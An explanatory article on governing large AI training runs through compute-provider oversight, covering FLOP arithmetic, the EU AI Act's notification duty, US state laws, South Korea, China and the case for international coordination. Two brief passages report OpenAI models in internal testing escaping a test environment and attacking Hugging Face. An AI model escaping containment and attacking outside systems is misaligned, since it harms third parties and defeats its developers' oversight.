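# Compute-provider oversight and the international governance of large AI training runs

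## What a large training run is, and who can see it

Compute-provider oversight is a set of rules that require companies running large AI data centres to identify their customers, record how much computing each one uses, and sometimes pass that information to a government. It overlaps with rules that require developers to notify a public authority when they are training a large AI model. Governments have mostly written these rules one jurisdiction at a time, but the work they cover often involves several countries, so there is an ongoing dispute about whether states should set the rules jointly, and on whose terms.

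The case for starting with computing power ("compute") is practical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to withhold. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects. A large run needs thousands of them in a building that draws a great deal of power, and only a few companies can make the best ones, so a government can in principle find them, count them and restrict who gets them. The paper also concedes that controlling compute does nothing about dangerous systems that need little of it, such as some specialised military ones.

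### Training, more training, and use

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict the next fragment. For several years, nearly all the effort went into this stage. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI scaled up pre-training by a factor of about a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4.

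After pre-training, developers now add a long stage of reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as writing code that must pass a test, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. This stage used to be a small final step, but it can now be the larger part of training. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, wrote in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it had spent more compute on this later training than on pre-training the underlying model. For a successor, Composer 2.5, it put the share of compute in additional training and reinforcement learning at 85%. Cursor started Composer 2.5 from an openly released model, so its proportions may not hold for a laboratory that pre-trains its own. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports less dramatic results in the same direction from experiments on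 much smaller models. The best share of the budget for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to about 28% for one with 680 million.

A "training run" may be two or more separate jobs, done months apart on different machines. When one company builds on another's open model, the jobs also have different owners.

The computing that produces a finished model's answers is called inference, and the same companies supply machines for both training and inference. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a supplier's training work tends to come from a few large, identifiable customers committed to long jobs, while its inference work consists of a very large number of small requests, many of them generated by other software. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to separate, because the model has to generate many attempts, which is itself inference, before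 it can learn from them.

### Counting the operations

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single calculation such as a multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that went into a model. The formula for it is short:

**training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

A chip's peak speed is the number of FLOP per second it could perform if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. The rest is lost while the chip waits for data or other chips, or recovers from faults. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how a cloud company could do the same calculation for each of its customers and report the results twice a year.

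A training run of 10^26 FLOP, a size that appears in several legal thresholds, would need roughly 38,000 Nvidia H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. The H100 is a widely used AI chip with a peak speed of about 9.9×10^14 FLOP per second at dense 16-bit precision. At that utilisation, one chip does about 2.6×10^21 FLOP in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of around 60,000 chips for the same assumptions, but by this calculation that many would do about 1.6×10^26 FLOP.

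The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed that reinforcement learning reaches 5 to 20% of peak speed (an appendix uses a lower range, 1 to 10%). At 10%, the same 38,000 chips running for the same 90 days would do about 2.9×10^25 FLOP, less than a third of the original total, for about the same rental bill. A larger cluster would shorten the run. Cursor has described a cluster called Colossus 2 as equivalent to a million H100s. If a developer could use the whole cluster for one job at 34% utilisation, the job would reach 10^26 FLOP in about three and a half days.

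FLOP, the total number of operations performed, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the rate at which a set of machines could perform them, whether or not they are switched on. Laws use both. For example, the US export rule of November 2026 on remote access to advanced chips sets a threshold in "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, so it counts capacity. A customer with a modest cluster can still reach a very large total by running it for a long time.

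A company that rents out machines already knows most of the inputs to the formula. The number of chips and the hours are on the invoice, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed. Utilisation is harder to establish. Where the company cannot measure it directly, Avellar and Grunewald suggest using a default assumption or estimating it from power consumption. The result is the customer's total use, which can be much larger than any one run. Denain and Wu estimated that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the figures were 22.6% and 12.3% over slightly later periods. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These estimates have wide error bars and are shares of spending, not of FLOP, but they show that a customer's bill sets a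 ceiling on the size of its largest run without revealing the actual size. Whether a provider can tell one kind of job from another is a separate technical question.

### Who owns the machines

AI chips, also called accelerators, do the arithmetic in a training run. A node is a single computer containing several of these chips. A cluster is many nodes connected by a fast network, which can work on one job as if it were one machine. A data centre is the building that houses the cluster, along with its power supply and cooling.

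A compute provider is the company that makes this capacity available, and it may have data centres in many countries. Heim and colleagues do not count businesses that only sell access to a finished model as compute providers, because customers of these businesses cannot choose what to run on the hardware.

Developers get compute in roughly three ways, and the differences matter for oversight because they determine whether anyone outside the developer has a record of the training run.

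Some AI developers own their data centres. Meta, for example, supplies computing power mainly to its own teams. When the developer is also the provider, the only usage logs are its own. Heim and colleagues want rules to cover this case explicitly, so that a technology company cannot escape them by saying it has no customers.

Other developers rely on a close partner for compute. When Heim and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had such an arrangement with Microsoft, and Anthropic had ties to both Amazon and Google. The partner keeps separate records, but it also has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the developer, so it is not a disinterested source.

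The remaining route is to rent computing hardware, which the industry calls infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The customer pays to use the hardware remotely and decides what to run on it. Denain and Wu found from MiniMax's stock-market filing that the company used only cloud services for its research and development compute. Z.ai appears to have relied mainly on outside suppliers too. Most proposals for provider oversight are designed for rented compute. The provider knows who is paying, how many chips they have and for how long, but it ordinarily does not look at the customer's code or data.

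Renting can involve several companies. In colocation, one firm owns the building and supplies the power, while another installs the computers and may rent them to a third. An analyst at MBSB Research, quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), noted that colocation operators may know little about who uses the machines in their halls. The data-centre operator and the compute provider can therefore be different companies with different information.

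### Three duties that all go by the name of reporting

When people talk about reporting large training runs, they may mean any of three things.

In a notification, a developer tells an authority that it is planning, is carrying out, or has finished a training run above a certain size. Only the developer can give this notice well in advance or say what the model is for. The weakness is that the authority relies on the word of the company it oversees.

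A compute provider can report to an authority that a particular customer has used, or has arranged to use, enough compute for a large training run. The provider can do this without the customer's help, so the authority can use the report to check the developer's own account. Such reporting depends on a know-your-customer (KYC) duty to establish who the customer is and who owns it. A KYC duty alone does not require the provider to share what it finds unless an authority makes a lawful request.

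An operator's report that a cluster exists gives its location and size but no information about any run. The cluster might be training a model, answering chatbot queries or sitting idle.

US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 illustrates all three, though it is not a guide to current law. It required developers to report their large runs, providers to report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10^26 operations, and owners of clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with fast enough networking, to report the clusters' locations. The worked example's cluster of 38,000 H100s has a peak speed of about 3.8×10^19 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, well under the cluster threshold, but it could take a run past 10^26 operations in a little over 90 days. The order would therefore have required a report of the run but not of the cluster. Heim and colleagues made the more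 general point that the cluster threshold would miss some machines able to train the most advanced models.

Proposals do not always separate the reporting duties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats notice of a run as one requirement and combines reports on large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs in another. In practice, those two reports could come from different companies, and they provide different information.

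### One run, several governments

Suppose a developer in Canada rents 38,000 H100s in Malaysia for 90 days from a provider headquartered in the United States. The finished model goes on sale worldwide.

The Canadian government has jurisdiction over the developer. If it has a law to that effect, it can require the developer to notify it of the training run, but it will learn only what the developer chooses to report. The usage logs that would confirm the developer's figures belong to an American compute provider. The US government is better placed to get those logs, but they would show only an account, a quantity of chips and a number of hours, not what the customer was making. Malaysia has jurisdiction over the building, the power lines and the customs post. The countries where people will use the model have no authority over the developer, the provider or the site, and may first hear of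 the model when it launches.

Malaysia's part in this story is closer to fact than the rest. In November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, described a planned disclosure duty for data centres. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that applicants would have to declare who operates the site, where it is and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the usual type of AI chip) they are bringing in. The ministry would then know that a cluster exists, but not who was renting the chips. Later that month the minister said his officials did not yet have details of the operators' customers in China. The MBSB analyst found this understandable, as no one had previously required operators to hand over such details and most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. On 1 December Johari told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing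 these chips," and asked Washington for a list, as The Straits Times reported in *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysia was responding to US export controls and the suspected diversion of chips, not trying to track training runs. But if its government does not know who is importing the chips, it is unlikely to know what anyone trains on them. Another host country might know more.

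The request to Washington also involves the country the chips come from. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the US rule of 19 November 2026 requires suppliers of advanced chips to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are companies from China or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule also covers access through an intermediary. Some information about customers in Malaysia can therefore now reach American suppliers, and through them potentially the US government, without going through the Malaysian government. A Canadian developer with no ties to the listed countries would not trigger the rule's licence requirement, however large its training run.

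If the developer in the example instead splits the job equally between two providers in two countries, each provider's logs will show about 5×10^25 FLOP, half the true figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies this as the main limit of provider records, which cover only the provider's own customers and leave out machines that developers own. Avellar and Grunewald think cloud companies would probably need a shared system for comparing customer data, similar to the one US banks use against fraud. For the split run, that system would have to compare data across a border.

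## What national law now requires to be reported

A shared system for comparing customers' usage, like the one Avellar and Grunewald suggest, would need usage records. The main AI reporting laws of late 2026 do not require anyone to report these. The laws place duties on developers. Of the regimes described here, only the European Union's requires a developer to notify a public authority of a training run because of its size. California and New York require safety documents and incident reports, South Korea requires the results of risk management, and China requires companies to register AI services they offer to the public.

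### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, because its task is too narrow.

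Developers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", a smaller class, must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission in a version consolidated to July 2026, the law presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this class once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

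In the Act, "provider" means a company that develops a model and puts it on the market. The term does not cover compute providers, and the notification duty does not apply to them.

That duty is in *Article 52*, also in the European Commission's consolidated text. The developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition means the duty can apply before a run begins. The Commission reasons that developers set aside the machines before starting a run of this size, so they can and should estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run. If the estimate is over 10^25, the two weeks begin. If it is under, the developer must keep tracking the total through training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify the Commission if later work will take it over the threshold.

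The 90-day run on 38,000 H100s from the earlier example would use about 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. The developer would have to submit a notice within two weeks of estimating that total, quite possibly before training starts. If it made no estimate beforehand, the run would cross 10^25 FLOP around the ninth day and the notice would be due by about the twenty-third, with two months of training left. A million H100s, however, could finish the same run in three and a half days. If the developer made its estimate just before starting, a notice sent on the last permitted day would arrive after the run had ended.

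The notice can be short. The European Commission asks for the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and a description of how the developer estimated it. The Commission does not list the machines' location or owner among the details to report, though a developer that estimates compute from its hardware use may reveal something about its chips when it explains its method.

### How the EU counts

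The Commission's general rule is that developers should include in that number all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This covers pre-training, fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and the generation of private synthetic data (training material that a model produces). If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute used to produce all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best 10.

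The same logic seems to apply to the compute used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, because those attempts contribute to the finished model's capabilities. This is an inference, since the Commission's example concerns synthetic data. The total may exclude the compute for training a separate reward model, which scores the attempts. It may also exclude compute used for evaluations and safety testing, research that only taught the staff something, failed experiments whose results the developer discarded, and synthetic data that anyone can download.

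The exclusion for distillation could matter more than the others. In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate another, usually larger, "parent" model. The European Commission lets developers leave the compute that trained the parent out of the new model's total. Suppose a company uses 10^26 FLOP to train a parent that it never sells, then 5×10^24 to distill a smaller model, including the compute needed to generate the parent's outputs for training. On the counting rule alone, the smaller model is at half the threshold. The Commission could argue that the two are one model, because it treats everything a developer does downstream of a large pre-training run as part of one model's life, and it mentions distillation in explaining why it reads "model" so broadly. The two passages support different conclusions, and a court may have to decide between them.

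A company that starts from another developer's weights must add the compute used to train them to its own total. Separately, a company that modifies another developer's systemic-risk model must give notice if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Cursor's figures put additional training at 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, which shows how easily a company could exceed that threshold if its starting model were classed as systemic-risk.

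Developers may choose between two methods of estimation. One is the chip-based formula from the previous section. The other works from the model. For a large model of the common "dense" type, which uses all its weights on every piece of text, the approximation is:

**training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens**

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it processes. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, roughly two to process the token and four to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The European Commission gives a smaller example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which uses 7.5×10^22 FLOP.

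Whichever method the developer uses, the actual compute must be within 30% of the figure it reports. That is a sensible margin for a forecast, but it means that an estimate just below the threshold can turn out to be too low. A developer that estimates 9.0×10^24 FLOP in good faith, and so sends no notice, could actually use 1.17×10^25 and still be within the margin. The duty to keep monitoring should catch such cases.

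The EU method handles a training run split between two compute providers better than provider records do, because the developer must add up the total itself. Two halves of 5×10^25 FLOP count as 10^26 FLOP wherever the machines are. But the Commission has only the developer's calculation to rely on.

### Models that never go on sale

It is less clear whether the duty covers a model that the developer never intends to release. The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and the Act defines a "provider" as someone who places a model on the EU market. Zhang Ying argues in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) that these definitions leave a structural gap. The OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were in internal testing, the stage the definition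 seems to exclude.

The argument is strong for a model that will never leave the company but weaker for one intended for release. The Commission counts a model's life from the start of the large pre-training run. When the rules began to apply on 2 August 2025, it expected developers to notify it within two weeks if they were training, or planning to train, a systemic-risk model "with a view to placing the model on the market". On this reading, a run is in scope before any product exists if the developer intends to market the model. But the guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The Commission's reading is weakest against a developer that says it has not yet decided whether to release a model, or whether to release it in Europe.

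### After the notice

A developer whose model has crossed the 10^25 threshold can still argue that the model is an exception. It must show, with evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results, that the model does not match the most advanced ones. It cannot rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add, because the European Commission holds that these manage the risk but do not prove it is absent. The full obligations apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees, they end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

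If a developer does not notify the European Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk and may fine the company. *Article 52* also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The public should therefore learn which models are listed, but it has no right to see the developers' notices.

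Article 78, the Act's confidentiality rule, covers those notices. In its guidelines, the European Commission commits to protecting intellectual property, business secrets and public security when handling information it obtains through supervision. That commitment does not settle whether the Commission could pass a notice to a regulator in, say, Canada or Malaysia, which depends on the terms of Article 78.

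### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty to notify carried no penalty for its first year, until the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Amendments that took effect a few days before these powers began postponed many of the Act's other deadlines, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* lists the general-purpose rules among those that stayed on schedule.

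The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, another legal commentary, gives the date as 29 August. The later date is most likely that of the announcement, since Huxiu reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed the requests on the 29th.

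Mondaq describes two sets of requests from the Office. One covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, and it also covered copyright. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) cites a Commission spokesman who named the same two broad subjects. Neither account mentions compute estimates or missing notices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission has therefore used its powers, but there is no public sign that it has used them to test a compute figure.

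Some of the Act's supporters think the EU could not properly verify what companies declare about themselves. Uuk reports an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, because the heaviest obligations depend on those declarations. Compute use is one of their two examples. The most obvious independent evidence would be a cloud company's usage records, but the power to request information under Article 91, as Mondaq describes it, applies to developers of general-purpose models. The Commission could presumably use it to ask a developer for its cloud invoices, but the evidence would still come from the company under examination.

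The threshold may change. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend it when technical progress makes that necessary, and the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the 10^25 figure as "currently under review". Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to exceed it within months and that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and member governments had urged one. The consolidated text of July still sets the threshold at 10^25.

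### California, New York and Illinois

American state laws set a higher compute threshold than the EU and impose different requirements. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which the EU also counts. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training a model with the intention of using that much compute, but it does not have to tell anyone that training has begun.

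SB 53 as signed requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and keep it up to date on a yearly cycle.

Developers must report two things directly to the state government. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. This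 second duty is the closest the law comes to requiring reports on unreleased models. It might alert California to a system that the EU's market-based definition misses, but only once the company is using that system, and the company does not have to state the training compute.

The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The law lets state officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments as recipients.

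New York's RAISE Act follows a similar pattern. Large developers have had to register since November 2026, before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Registration identifies the companies but does not cover what they are training in a given month. From January they will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

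Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring a yearly audit by a third party. In a brief description of the measure in a commentary carried by Huxiu, Zhang notes that it regulates the development of models as well as their deployment, although the main disclosures in the state laws still come at deployment. Control over earlier activity is indirect, through assessments of internal use and the yearly audit. An auditor who sees a company's records might well learn about a large training run, but some months after it happened. None of the three states requires companies to give notice of training.

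### What Washington required until January 2025

The United States briefly required such a notice. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the president require information from industry. Companies developing a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report their current and planned training to the federal government. They also had to report who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests in which experts try to make the model misbehave. The threshold was only 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

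The order separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. This applied to clusters in a single data centre with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second and a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, which takes roughly 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule on cloud companies' foreign customers, which it did in January 2024.

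These thresholds were interim. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report each quarter any qualifying training run or cluster they had under way or planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule.

No general federal reporting duty appears to have replaced it. In December 2025 Trump signed an order, aimed mainly at state AI laws, that directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, but the order does not itself require developers to report anything. The export rule of November 2026 puts new demands on suppliers of computing power, but these depend on who the customer is, not on the size of the training run.

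### The customer check that California nearly adopted

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, was the most detailed attempt to give compute providers a role. It is best known for the safety duties it would have put on developers, but one section would have applied to anyone operating a computing cluster. The bill defined a cluster much as the executive order did, with the same 10^20 capacity.

The duty began when a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. The operator had to find out who the customer was, how it was paying and what its business purpose was, and then assess whether it intended to train a covered model. If the customer used that much compute again, the operator had to check again. The operator also had to log the IP addresses the customer connected from, keep its records for seven years,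 and be able to shut down everything the customer was running.

Under these provisions, operators would have kept know-your-customer records and given them to the attorney general only on request, rather than reporting to the state automatically. That would still have given California an account of the training run from someone other than the developer, which the EU lacks.

It would also have had the same gap as the executive order, because the operator's duty depended on cluster size. A company whose only cluster was the 38,000 H100s in the earlier example would have had no duty to check its customer, however long the training run lasted.

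Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. When he signed SB 53 a year later, the section on cluster operators had gone.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also uses compute as a trigger. A presidential decree under the Act set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute and added conditions about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people. A company responsible for such a system must identify and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, set up a way of responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry learns how the company manages the system but does not get advance notice of a training run.

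Large foreign companies with no office in Korea must appoint a local representative to handle these submissions. The ministry can order a company to correct a failing and, if the company ignores the order, fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,000). The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. Renting 38,000 H100s for 90 days at an assumed $2 an hour per chip would cost around $164 million, so the fine would hardly affect a developer's plans, though the prospect of a public dispute with the ministry might.

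China's rules have no compute threshold. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can require companies to explain their training data, including its sources, scale and types, and how they labelled it. Companies may also have to describe their hardware on application forms, but no requirement in the Measures depends on what they report.

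The Chinese regulator is mainly concerned with what a service might tell the public, and a small model can cause that kind of trouble as easily as a large one. The Measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a model above 10^26 FLOP for internal use without filing anything under them, while a start-up offering the public a modest chatbot would have to go through the whole procedure.

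### The duties side by side

| Regime | Trigger | Who reports | When | To whom | What they disclose | Maximum penalty | Sharing abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, used or planned | Developer | Within two weeks of reaching or foreseeing the threshold | European Commission | Compute estimate and method | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Depends on Article 78 |
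| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; some duties need revenue over $500 million | Developer | At deployment; quarterly for internal use; 15 days or 24 hours for incidents | The public; Office of Emergency Services | Safety framework, transparency report, risk summaries, incidents | $1 million per violation | Foreign governments not among listed recipients |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developer | Developer | Registration from November 2026; 72 hours for incidents | The public; Department of Financial Services | Company registration, safety framework, incidents | $1 million, then $3 million | Unclear |
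| Illinois SB 315 | Development and deployment of frontier models | Developer | Mainly at deployment; yearly audit | Unclear | Risk assessments, third-party audit | Unclear | Unclear |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, plus other conditions | AI company, or its local representative | After risk-management work | Ministry of Science and ICT | Results of risk management | 30 million won, for ignoring an order | Unclear |
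| China Interim Measures | Public service able to influence opinion | Company offering the service | Around launch | Cyberspace Administration | Algorithm details, security assessment | Includes suspension of the service | Unclear |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked 2025) | 10^26 operations; cluster of 10^20 operations per second | Developer; owner of cluster | During or before training; on acquiring a cluster | Federal government | Training plans, security, test results; cluster location and power | None set in the order | Unclear |
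| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Customer using enough compute for a covered model | Cluster operator | On request | State attorney general | Customer's identity, payment, purpose and access records | Never in force | Never in force |

The owner or operator of the machines has a duty of its own only in the last two rows, and neither of those is law. In every other row, the information comes from the developer or the company selling the service. Export controls also impose duties on compute providers, and Malaysia's planned disclosures may soon do so, but governments designed these to find out where chips go and who uses them.

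If the Canadian developer renting machines in Malaysia plans to sell its model in Europe, the Commission should receive a compute figure around the time training starts, earlier than any other authority in the table. The developer would also have to publish documents when it launched the model in California, if the training run used more than 10^26 operations. But none of the laws in force in the table would require the American company that owns the machines to send its usage logs to anyone.

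## The view that oversight of compute providers should be agreed internationally

Some researchers think governments should agree internationally on what compute providers must check about large customers, what records providers must keep, and who may see those records. They think a law in one country would not be enough, even if that country were the United States, which has the biggest cloud companies and could require them to report their largest customers.

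*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) presents the most systematic version of this view. It ranks nine areas of AI policy by how much each would gain from international cooperation, using four factors that push states to cooperate: cross-border externalities, regulatory arbitrage, uneven governance capacity and interoperability. The paper finds strong benefits in compute-provider oversight, content provenance (tracing where a text or image came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management protocols. It finds lower or mixed benefits in data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation.

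Provider oversight and chip distribution concern the same machines, yet they came out on opposite sides.

### The four factors applied to compute providers

The factors and verdicts come from Dennis and colleagues. The application to compute providers below is reconstructed from other sources and uses the earlier example of a Canadian developer that rents an American company's machines in Malaysia.

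A cross-border externality is an effect that one country's choices have on people elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international panel of experts, points out that an AI system can do harm outside the country where it was trained. If the Canadian model turned out to be good at attacking power grids, the victims could be anywhere. A country that polices its cloud companies pays for the policing, but much of the benefit goes to people abroad, so each government has a reason to do less than governments would collectively want. This argument has a gap, because a training run does not usually harm anyone while it is under way (though the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing). The benefit of watching providers therefore depends on what a government does with the information.

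Regulatory arbitrage looks easier with rented compute than in most industries. A chemical company has to build a plant abroad to avoid a safety rule, but an AI developer can avoid a reporting rule by signing a contract with a provider in another country, without moving its staff. The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by one of the institutes behind the report, describes arbitrage as a threat to competitive position. On that reading, the first country to act could lose cloud business as well as its ability to monitor the developer. The ease of moving does not show that developers actually move training runs for this reason, which is an empirical question.

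Governments vary widely in their capacity to oversee compute providers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers found 132 public cloud regions (groups of large, connected data centres) with AI chips. These were spread over 33 countries, only 24 of which had hardware suited to training. Brazil was the only one of the 33 in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa. Most governments therefore have no public cloud of this kind on their territory to regulate. Even a government that does may lack the capacity to oversee it. Malaysia's trade minister, for example, has said that his government does not know who is importing the chips. A shared scheme would let these governments use checks that a provider or another government had already made.

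Interoperability affects whether the oversight works at all, not just how much paperwork companies have to do. When the Canadian developer splits its run between providers in two countries, somebody has to add up the two providers' figures, which requires both to count in the same unit, over the same period, and identify the customer in the same way. If one country measures the speed of the chips and the other measures the total operations, the two reports cannot be added.

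Interoperability is the strongest of the four reasons because the problem with the split training run follows from arithmetic, while the arbitrage argument depends on a prediction about how companies will behave.

### Renting machines and shipping chips

One reason the conclusion differs for chip distribution may be that an export is final. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, note that once chips have left the country, the exporting government can neither take them back nor control what the buyer does with them. Buyers can also combine many small purchases into a large cluster. A cloud customer, by contrast, has only temporary use of the chips, and the provider knows how much each customer is using and can stop the service at any point. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, from the Centre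 for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, rates a government's ability to adjust its control as "none" after an export and as high for rented compute.

A government that controls chip exports makes its main decision once, before shipment, and few governments are in a position to make it. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. A state with influence over such a narrow supply can do much to control exports with only a few partners. Oversight of rented computing power, by contrast, has to continue for as long as the rental does, and the customer, the provider and the data center may be subject to three different governments.

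The contrast is imperfect. If an American provider can switch off a customer in Malaysia, the US government could order it to do so without asking any other country. Chip controls also need foreign help once the chips have arrived, as Malaysia's request for a list of Nvidia's buyers shows. And if "chip distribution" covers both who may export chips and how countries should share scarce ones, finality explains only part of the result. The Centre for Future Generations still concludes that governments should make rules nationally, or at least internationalise them less, in the areas with lower or mixed benefits.

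### Four roles for a provider

In their ranking, Dennis and colleagues identify provider oversight as a good subject for cooperation. Heim and colleagues describe four roles that providers would play: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

As a securer, a compute provider protects its data centre and network, including the weights of the customer's model. Heim and colleagues think many providers' existing defences, combined with sensible precautions by the customer, are probably good enough against opportunistic thieves but not against persistent, well-funded ones. This is probably the least controversial of the roles, because customers want the protection too.

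A compute provider acting as a record keeper mostly keeps information it already collects for billing. The records can show a government how demand for compute is changing, link an account to a real company, and help investigators trace a system after an accident. In many cases the provider would keep the records to itself until an authority had a legal basis for requesting them.

A verifier compares what customers claim with what the provider can measure. For example, a customer might say that it used its chips to train several small models, none large enough to report. The provider would check whether the pattern of use fitted that account, as far as it could without reading the customer's code. Heim and colleagues compare this to selective tax audits, with spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for riskier work. The EU's notification system has no such check. The United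 Nations brief says, more generally, that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

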